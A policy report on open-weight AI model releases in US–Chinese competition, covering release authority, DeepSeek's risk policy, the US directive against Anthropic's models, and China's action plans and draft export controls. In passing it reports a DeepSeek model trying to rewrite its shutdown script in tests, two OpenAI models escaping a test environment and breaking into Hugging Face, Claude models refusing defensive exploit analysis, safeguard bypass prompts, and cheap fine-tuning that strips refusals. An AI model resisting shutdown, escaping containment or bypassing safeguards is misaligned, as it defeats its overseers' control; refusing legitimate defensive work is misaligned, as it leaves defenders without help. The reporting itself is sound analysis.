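# Open-weight AI releases in US–Chinese competition, and whether either power would accept an international arbiter

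## What is an open-weight release, and who decides on one today?

An open-weight release is the publication of an AI model's weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They determine how the model responds to what a user types, so anyone who has the weights effectively has the model. Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Training a model of that size takes a great deal of money and computing power, but once its weights are published, others can copy it by downloading them.

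These releases became part of the rivalry between the United States and China in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published a reasoning model far stronger than outsiders had expected. Both governments now encourage open weights but have also begun to claim a say in which models developers release.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Most people use AI without handling a model's weights. They type into a website or an app, or their software sends requests to a company's servers through a programming interface (an API). If the developer keeps the weights to itself, the model is closed. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are the best-known examples. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) puts closed models at one end of a spectrum and open-source models, whose developers publish the weights, training data and training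 code, at the other. Open-weight models lie between the two, because their developers publish the weights but may keep the training data and code private.

People often use "open source" and "open weights" interchangeably. DeepSeek describes its own approach as open-source, and the reporter Gu Yekai explains in People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that "open source" in AI mostly means open weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object in *Beyond the Binary* that this overstates how transparent the models are, since nobody can rebuild one without its data and code. Some developers publish more than the weights. The American chipmaker Nvidia, for example, releases most of the data behind its Nemotron models, as Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*. But missing data and code matter little to the question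 of who may release a model, because the weights alone are enough to run and change it.

### What a downloader can do

A company that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own machines, so the developer never receives its data or queries and cannot cut off its access. Hardware limits who can do this. Some open-weight models need specialised machines, while others fit on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Anyone can download a model like Kimi K3, but not everyone can run it at home.

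Anyone who downloads the model can also train it further, which is called fine-tuning. *中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (Wu, 2026) reports that the American legal-AI company Harvey spent about two months fine-tuning Kimi K3 in some 1,750 simulated legal work settings. The resulting model, Tenet, fully completed nearly twice as many general legal tasks as the original. The company behind the American code editor Cursor similarly built its programming model, Composer 2, on an earlier Kimi model. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but customers must work within the developer's limits.

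Users can also run an open-weight model without the developer's safeguards. A hosted model usually has two kinds. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, which builds the refusals into the weights, and runs filters on its own servers to check what goes in and what comes out. The filters do not come with the download, and a user can undo the trained refusals by fine-tuning, with what Özcan and colleagues call minimal cost and effort. They add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the refusals by accident while training a model for something harmless.

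In a recent test, Concordia AI, a safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The 40% figure is the relevant one for someone who has downloaded the weights. The result covers one behaviour in one model, and the gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

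Safeguards hinder defenders too. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack, Claude models refused much of the work because analysing an exploit resembles carrying one out. The staff got useful answers from a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Brookings cites the episode as evidence that open weights can help security as well as harm it, which seems fair, though it does not show how often either happens.

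### Why a release is final, and why it is everyone's

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because there was a possible way to bypass their cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department later reversed its decision on Fable 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), who recount this in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, think the order was a mistake. The order could take effect because the weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled.

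The day after the order, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and share them. No government can do to GLM-5.2 what the Commerce Department did to Fable 5. Z.ai could delete its own copy, and a court could order a repository to remove another, but people who had already downloaded the weights would keep them and could share them again. Özcan and colleagues say there is "no undo button". A stricter licence would do little to change this. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

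Developers in other countries can also build on published weights. A day after Z.ai's release, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore's national model now builds on Qwen as well, and Washington had no say in either model.

A government's decision on a release therefore affects other countries too. If Beijing allows a release, Americans live with the consequences, and vice versa. A government can still restrict use at home. Brand and Lambert report, for example, that in October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security excluded DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement. But a government cannot recall the copies. A government that permits a release decides the matter for all the others, while one that forbids a release keeps that capability out of public hands only until a developer in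 another country publishes a model as strong.

### Who holds release authority

Release authority is the power to decide whether a model's weights may be made public. The developer holds it first, and its managers mostly decide by criteria they choose themselves. Özcan and colleagues complained in July 2025 that one company could freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

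DeepSeek put its criteria in writing on December 3, 2026. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, describes how they work. The company treats online service and open weights as separate channels and assesses each on its own. Before opening a model it tests the model without the server filters in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area it then assigns the model a level by comparison with other developers' models:

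- L1: weaker than the strongest open-weight model available. DeepSeek may publish the weights once the model passes its safety evaluations.
- L2: at least as strong as the best open-weight model, but short of the best models that users can reach only through a provider. The model needs further analysis and strict mitigations.
- L3: level with those best models or ahead of them. DeepSeek may publish only if its evaluation shows a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines, the outcomes it has decided never to permit.

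At L2 and above, an internal DeepSeek ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of weights. Its members come from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and it may invite outside experts when it sees a need.

The levels are relative to what other developers have released, so a model that counts as L2 today drops to L1 as soon as a rival publishes something stronger. Withholding a capability that is already public protects nobody, but this approach also means that the least cautious capable developer, in any country, partly sets DeepSeek's standard. Liu has a different doubt, which is that a company may not keep such commitments once they lose it business.

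The state in which a developer works can also forbid a release by law or discourage one by pressure. American law on this is unsettled. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets up a voluntary review of advanced models and disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order to Anthropic came ten days later. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the administration's still unpublished framework a de facto licensing system. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating weights, and nobody yet knows whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment.

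China's government has firmer controls. A company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration before offering an AI service to the public. In October 2026 Beijing also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. Days later, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The proposed controls would apply to transfers of the technology itself, not to foreigners' use of Chinese models through apps and websites. Brand and Lambert thought the alarm about the proposal was overblown because open-source technology would be approved automatically. Even so, the approval procedure would give the state a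 way to refuse releases if it later chose to.

No international body has authority over open-weight releases. Özcan and colleagues found no agreed international approach to open weights in 2025, or even a common voluntary standard for developers. The European Union comes closest. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess risks and report incidents, and it gained enforcement powers in August 2026, but these cover only its own market, and neither the United States nor China is a member. The *International AI Safety Report*, to which experts from some thirty countries contribute, is a scientific assessment with no authority over developers. Its 2026 edition warned that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

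### Who publishes weights in late 2026

| Developer | Models | Are the weights public? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| Anthropic | Claude | No | Brookings |
| OpenAI | GPT (main line) | No | Brookings |
| Meta | Llama 4, Muse Glimmer | Yes, for these | Özcan and colleagues; Hedlin |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3.5 Super | Yes, with most of the data | Brand and Lambert |
| Reflection | Beam 1.0 | Yes | Brand and Lambert |
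| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling | Yes | Wu |
| **China** | | | |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | Yes | Brand and Lambert |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | People's Daily |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 | Yes | Hedlin |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Yes | Hedlin |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Yes | Brand and Lambert |

Google belongs on the American side as well. It keeps its flagship Gemini models closed and publishes the weights of smaller ones.

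The American companies with the strongest models keep them closed, and most American open-weight releases come from other companies. Several leading Chinese developers release the weights of their best models. Brand and Lambert call Beam the strongest American open model under a permissive licence. But Xiaomi had the top open model of any country in October on the ranking they cite, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. According to Hedlin, the British government's AI Security Institute in July put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so a rule that bound only American developers would not cover them.

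Any arrangement that covered both would need someone to apply it. The two governments' enthusiasm for open weights may be less of an obstacle to this than it seems, because how release authority should be used is a separate question from who should hold it. A government could want nearly every model published and still let an international body stop the rare dangerous one, or it could dislike open weights and still refuse to give foreigners a say. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. The question is whether promoting open weights itself rules out handing release authority to anyone else, or whether the two governments would refuse anyway, for reasons that have little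 to do with openness.

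## What does the United States say and do about open weights?

Federal officials under both President Biden and President Trump have let developers publish weights, though their reasons changed as the best open models stopped being American. In June 2026 the government showed that it would not always let a developer run a closed model.

### The Biden administration's position

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published a report on models with widely available weights. In the section on foreign policy, *Geopolitical Considerations*, the agency worried most that "countries of concern", a category that includes China, would build on American models. A company there could download a model, save the cost of training its own and learn how the Americans had made it. An army could run the model on its own machines, where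 the developer couldn't see how it was used. US controls on advanced chips would also lose some of their force, because they work by making strong models hard to train, and anyone who can download a strong model doesn't have to train one.

This matched the situation in 2024, when many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, and leading Chinese labs had used the architecture of Meta's Llama models to train their own.

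NTIA weighed these dangers against the prospect that the world would build on American models instead of a competitor's. Foreign governments and companies that had a good free model might not develop their own, and the United States would have more say over the norms for the technology. The agency did not claim to know whether the benefits outweighed the risks. It said the marginal risk, meaning how much open weights add to what foreign militaries could do anyway, was unknown. It also listed as a risk that other countries might impose international standards that conflict with American values and commercial interests, so the suspicion of outside rule-making predates the current administration.

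The Biden administration made its one attempt to control weights a week before it left office. On January 13, 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued what is usually called the AI Diffusion Rule (Gibson Dunn, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, 2025). The rule added an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, to the list of items that need an export licence. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the entry applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Nobody could export these models' weights to China, Russia or other countries under an arms embargo. Elsewhere, only companies based in the United States or its closest allies could store them, in data centres that met strict security standards.

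The rule exempted open-weight models. Export-control law generally does not cover technology that is already public, a principle known as the publication exemption. A company therefore could not send a powerful model's weights to a customer in China, but it could publish them for everyone, including that customer. A licence requirement for a file that anyone can download would achieve little, but the exemption also let a developer take its model out of the controls simply by publishing it.

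The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. A year later, the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described it as a rule under a "non-enforcement policy", so it may not have been formally rescinded, though the effect on developers is much the same.

### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, six months after DeepSeek's reasoning model appeared, the White House published its AI Action Plan. The passage on open weights, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, begins with practical benefits. Startups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, organisations can keep sensitive data in-house, and academics need the weights for their experiments.

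Turning to the rest of the world, the White House wrote that America needs leading open models "founded on American values". The passage does not define those values, but other parts of the plan give some idea of them. In those parts, the White House tells federal agencies to buy only from developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias", and to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. It also asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Some of this is American party politics and matters little to a bank in Jakarta choosing a model. The concern about censorship is more relevant abroad, because a model keeps the effects of its training wherever people download it.

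According to the plan, open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in research and in parts of business. NTIA had made nearly the same argument, but it also considered the risk of foreign armies using American weights. The plan's passage on open models doesn't mention that risk.

US policy is that whether and how to release a model, open or closed, is "fundamentally up to the developer", and that the government should create a supportive environment for open models. This is the closest thing the United States has to an official doctrine on release authority, but it has no legal force, and the word "fundamentally" leaves some room for exceptions.

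Five recommended measures follow, and three of them concern access to computing and other research resources:

- The government should help create spot and forward markets for computing power, like those for commodities, so that startups and academics need not sign long contracts with the big cloud companies.
- It should work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models and data through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme.
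- It should build a permanent organisation to run NAIRR.
- The White House science office should publish a new national plan for AI research.
- NTIA should bring companies and others together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

None of the five pays for a leading open model or tests one before release. The White House set no deadline or budget for any of them, so it is hard to say when an agency has carried one out. By contrast, an order that Trump signed the same day gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme for exporting American AI, and the department announced the launch on the ninetieth day, October 21, 2025, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. But the programme promotes whole packages of chips, models and services, and the American model in a package can be open or closed.

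### The order against Anthropic

The executive order of June 2, 2026 followed the plan's general approach. It required the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers could then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before giving it to other trusted partners. In the White House's text, the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing explicitly applies to "publication" and "distribution", so it covers the release of weights.

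Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access either model. The requirement included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

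The legal basis was new. Export controls cover goods, software and technical information that go to foreigners. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and that in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had told companies that letting foreigners use software on a remote server was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department that power, which suggests that some legislators thought the department didn't already have it. The letter relied partly on a regulation about items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown grants that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for using that regulation. But a licence requirement for every foreigner in every country had no precedent. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued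 to overturn it.

By Anthropic's account, the danger that prompted the letter seems small. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic had an incentive to play the danger down, but its results are specific and others could check them. If they are right, the directive denied Anthropic's customers a capability they could still get from a Chinese company.

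On June 26 the Commerce Department let approved partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after Fable 5 went offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had by then trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to test them. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although the government had disclaimed any power to license models four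 weeks earlier.

OpenAI had a similar experience without a formal order. On June 26 it launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). A general launch had to wait for what Axios called a green light in July. Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step made the review system a licensing regime, but the steps together did, because every developer now knows what may happen if it declines a request.

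Conner accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, but he objects to the secrecy and the potential for abuse. He also notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. The directive may therefore have concerned the company as well as its model, though the government's treatment of OpenAI suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It objected that the government had done so without a process set by statute, using a letter that gave no specifics.

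### The summer debate over restrictions

None of this covered open weights, and that began to look like a gap after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, reported growing speculation that the administration would restrict open models, both for security and to slow the spread of Chinese ones.

On July 24 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and others answered with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 companies and organisations signed it. They concede that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably strong models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government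 to provide computing power and shared training resources and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also ask it to distinguish ordinary distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, from theft. At the time, officials were accusing Chinese developers of stealing American technology through distillation.

Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or applications, and free models are good for their business. That does not explain every signature, since OpenAI and Google signed although they keep their best models closed. Anthropic did not sign. Hugging Face's experience after its July break-in gives some support to the letter's point about defenders. The letter's standard for acting is its weak part. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is sensible for a product that a company can withdraw, but a company cannot withdraw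 published weights after the model is shown to cause harm.

On August 4 officials previewed the finished review framework to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the framework exempted open-weight models, but that officials told the companies they were considering covering them too. The White House has not published the text. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports a clause under which the framework does not restrict open models once developers have released them.

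Observers disagree about the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition, while Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, expected the exemption to help Chinese companies. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy thought the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models, since it depends on developers' cooperation. Hoefer is surely right about Moonshot and Alibaba, but the need for cooperation cannot explain why the framework leaves out American open models, because Meta and Nvidia could submit an open model for review as easily as OpenAI submits a closed one.

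### Measures against Chinese models

The government, as a customer, has acted against one Chinese developer, DeepSeek. The Department of Homeland Security's order is dated July 24, the same day as the open letter, but the public learned of it only in October, according to Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026). The order rests on a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, though they can ask for exceptions, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). The order does not cover national security systems. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek under the order, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*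 (2026).

The order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". A contractor that runs downloaded weights on its own servers would apparently lose its federal customers, even though it sends no data to China. The usual worry about Chinese AI services is that users' data will end up there.

Officials and legislators have considered going further. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, sets out the position in mid-October.

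| Measure | What it does or would do | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order | Removes DeepSeek from federal civilian systems | Issued July 2026 | Bot Mutiny |
| China FIREWALL Act | Would bar federal agencies from using models by "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on them | House bill, introduced October 1 | Zhou |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 | Would bar the Defense Department from using Chinese models, including those of ten named companies, and models derived from them | Not law by mid-October | Zhou |
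| Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist | Would cut off US access without a licence | Considered; not used against open-weight developers by mid-October | Axios; Zhou |
| Executive order on hosting | Would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches | Considered | Axios |
| Official advisory | Would discourage the use of Chinese models | Considered | Axios |

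The Senate provision would reach furthest into American industry. It counts a model as derived if its makers built it substantially from a restricted one by fine-tuning, merging or distillation. Cursor's Composer 2, which began as a Kimi model, would presumably count as derived. Zhou expects even narrow procurement rules to lead companies with federal customers to use fewer Chinese models elsewhere in their business.

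The United States still had no general ban by mid-October, and an American company could download Kimi K3 and build a product on it. One reason may be the practical difficulty that NTIA observed in 2024: a country that prohibits open weights has to keep its citizens off the foreign websites that host them, which would be a drastic step for the United States. Another may be that companies have begun to act on their own. Anthropic reported in October that new defences had cut by 90 to 99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders could extract for distillation. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that such defences reduce the need for the government to step in.

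### Stricter with closed models than with open ones

The US government has been strict about releases that a company can reverse, such as Fable 5, which came back with a better filter. But the review framework exempts open models, even though nobody can recall them.

Two reasons for this do not depend on any theory of openness. The strongest American models are closed, so a review based on capability will reach them first. An order to a company that runs its own servers also takes effect immediately, as the June letter did, whereas an order about Kimi K3 would come too late.

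Neither reason applies to an American company that is about to publish the weights of a frontier model, because the company still has full control of them and the government could still stop it. It is unclear whether officials would. The June letter required a licence before Anthropic's models went to any foreign person. Read literally, it would have forbidden Anthropic to publish weights without a licence, because posting them on a public repository makes them available to foreigners. The publication exemption and the disclaimer in the June 2 order both weigh against requiring one. Anthropic keeps its weights private, so the question never came up.

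For an international arbiter, this history matters more than the Action Plan's praise of open models. "Up to the developer" describes how power is divided between American companies and their own government, and in June 2026 the government took some of that power back overnight. So the administration does not object in principle to a developer being overruled. But it has so far kept that power for itself, and it may not want other governments even to examine the models. Conner lists as an unanswered question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, at Anthropic's invitation. An arbiter would need at least that much access to models from both countries.

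## What does China say and do about open weights?

China's government endorsed open source in AI before there were large language models to publish, and it has so far let Chinese companies publish their best ones. In official texts it also pairs openness with security, rarely stating which takes priority. In October 2026 it proposed rules that would require developers to obtain an automatic licence before publishing a very large model.

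### From a 2017 phrase to DeepSeek

Chinese officials use the phrase "open source and openness", which Webster traces to the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017. The plan's drafters meant open-source development in general and the sharing of technical advances across industries. They cannot have had language models in mind, because Google researchers had published the paper that led to those models only a few days earlier. Officials now use the phrase for open weights too, but it still has its wider meaning, so an official who repeats it hasn't promised that a company may publish a particular model.

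The companies had their own reasons for releasing open weights. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that keeping a model closed gives only a short-lived advantage, that a company's lasting value is in its team, and that publishing is more a cultural act than a commercial one. He said this before DeepSeek became famous, so he was not explaining a success after the fact, but expressing these views could also help a founder recruit idealistic engineers.

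Webster gives a more commercial explanation. Startups need investors and staff, and DeepSeek's release in January 2025 showed how much attention an open model can bring. Chinese developers are also short of advanced chips, which makes it hard to serve many users and train the next model at the same time. If a developer publishes the weights, other companies can serve some of those users.

DeepSeek's success probably surprised officials as well. Webster thinks many of them had believed China was further behind. The government then had a popular policy it had not really designed, and in the summer of 2025 it included open source in a proposal for the rest of the world.

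### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

The World AI Conference in Shanghai published China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) on July 26, 2025, three days after the White House released its AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan has thirteen points addressed to "all parties". It calls AI an "international public good" and sets no deadlines or penalties. Much of it concerns data, energy and help for developing countries.

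Point 5 of the plan calls for cross-border open-source communities and "secure, reliable open-source platforms". It also calls for an open-source compliance system and technical safety guidelines for the communities to follow. The plan does not specify who would write the guidelines or what would happen to a developer who ignored them.

The plan never uses the word "weights." Point 5 gives technical documentation and API documentation as examples of what developers should share. The list is open-ended, so it could include weights, but a company could follow the examples by publishing good documentation for a closed model.

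Point 5 ends with a call for countries to enable "the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". The plan doesn't define "non-sensitive" or say who decides. A government could endorse the whole plan and still forbid the release of its most capable models by calling them sensitive, or it could allow every model to be released. The wording was probably deliberate, since a document meant to win the support of many governments has to leave each of them some discretion, but as a result the plan can't be used to settle a dispute over any specific release.

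Point 10, on safety, also leaves room for limits on open releases. It asks governments to explore "categorized and tiered management", meaning stricter rules for riskier systems, and to build a system for testing and evaluating risks. Those rules could include a ban on publishing the riskiest models, though the plan doesn't propose one. Point 10 also suggests making AI services traceable, to prevent misuse. A provider that runs a model can keep records of its users, but nobody keeps such records once people have downloaded the model and copied it. This part of point 10 therefore suits closed models better than the open ones that point 5 encourages.

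The plan mentions national sovereignty in its opening principles and again in point 11, which would make the United Nations the main channel for AI governance. Point 11 also mentions respect for "developmental differences" between countries. Together with point 5, this suggests that each state would decide for itself which technology is sensitive. The plan supports a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI, but it describes the dialogue as a place for discussion and gives neither a say over releases.

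Point 12 comes a little closer to shared judgement by encouraging leading AI countries to build platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments, as part of their help to developing countries. Under mutual recognition, one country would accept another's test results instead of repeating the tests. That takes some trust, but it doesn't give a third party authority to settle disagreements between them.

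The Chinese plan includes companies as participants, alongside research institutes and individual citizens, and leaves who may publish a model to national law. It contains no statement like the one in the American plan of the same week, which left release decisions "fundamentally up to the developer".

### Xi's speech in July 2026

A year later Xi Jinping opened the conference in person, saying in his speech on July 17, 2026, that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this to mean that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risks.

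Webster objects that the line came from only one of four "views" in the speech. The first was about openness and shared benefit. The second called for stronger awareness of risk and for secure and controllable AI, and Xi ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. In English, "loss of control" suggests a system that escapes its operators, but Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Webster cites, notes that Xi uses "control" in broader senses. Mandarin also generally uses one word for both safety and security, so it can be hard to tell whether a sentence is about accidents, attackers or political order.

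On the same day, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and other departments issued an action plan for international cooperation on AI. The plan has measures in eight areas, including data, computing power and open source. According to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), it encourages countries to build international open-source communities together and calls for the global open-source ecosystem to be "open, inclusive, secure, and well-governed". These four adjectives are uncontroversial, but a regulator could not tell from them what to do when openness and security conflict.

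China has long paired development with security. Webster quotes Xi saying in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI require the state to give the two equal weight. Webster concludes from this that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them. That seems right, but it limits what we can learn from the speech, because Xi would probably have used the formula whether or not officials were worried about open models that month. The government's action on a specific model ten days later is better evidence.

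### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model yet, on July 27, 2026. Govrin, in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*, reports that it ranked first on Frontend Code Arena, a leaderboard for programming web interfaces, scoring 1,679 points to finish just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It also beat two other leading American models on several programming and agent benchmarks, at roughly 40% lower cost. Govrin runs a technology company and writes as an enthusiast, and leading one leaderboard doesn't make a model the best overall, but Moonshot was giving away a model close in ability to those American companies sold.

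K3's results were public before its weights, so the government had time to object. *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) reported on July 22 that Beijing was considering tighter controls on AI exports after K3's benchmark win, possibly in the next revision of its export catalogue. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) listed model weights, training data and chip designs among the things officials might control. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters reported the same month that authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others whether to restrict foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

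So officials were discussing controls on weights while the largest open model in the world was days from release, and they let Moonshot release it. Webster reasons that the government could have stopped K3, like DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 before it, and therefore did not regard any of them as an unacceptable risk. This is plausible, but it assumes that officials had made up their minds, and the ministries may not have agreed on anything by July 27. Later releases make Webster's reading more likely. For example, EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that a new Z.ai model became available for download in October, after the ministries had published their proposal.

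Webster also asks what might change Beijing's mind. Outsiders often expect the Communist Party to turn against open models once dissidents can use them to get around censorship. Webster doubts it, for several reasons:

- Chinese internet users pass through several layers of identity checks and surveillance, so the state could probably trace anyone who used a model to organise people at scale.
- The strongest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.
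- Developers build some political discipline into the weights before release.

The last reason is weaker than the others. Govrin cites independent censorship tests in which DeepSeek V3.2 failed about 81% of politically sensitive prompts, while Moonshot's Kimi scored 98.8%, level with Claude and GPT, and answered honestly about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. If the government lets Moonshot publish models that answer this openly, officials must be relying on their control of the network, as Webster's first reason suggests, rather than on what is in the weights.

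Webster thinks the more likely trigger is a model that people could use for serious cyberattacks on Chinese targets. That had evidently not happened by August, but the October proposal explicitly addresses hacking.

### The draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of export-controlled technologies. They would ban the export of 14 and require a licence to export the other 26. Announcement No. 48 (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026) lists 23 of the 40 under AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries say the revision is routine, since they have updated the catalogue several times since 2001, and that it isn't aimed at any country.

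The draft's banned exports would include AI technology for automatically generating and mutating malicious code, models trained on China's "core data" (the most protected category in Chinese data law), and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The draft would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities and of models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category. The rules would apply to models trained on protected data regardless of their size, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *"中国AI禁令"是怎么回事* (2026), an explanation by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster.

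For other large models, Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*, lists three thresholds. The draft would restrict the core technology of a model that meets any one of them:

- training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

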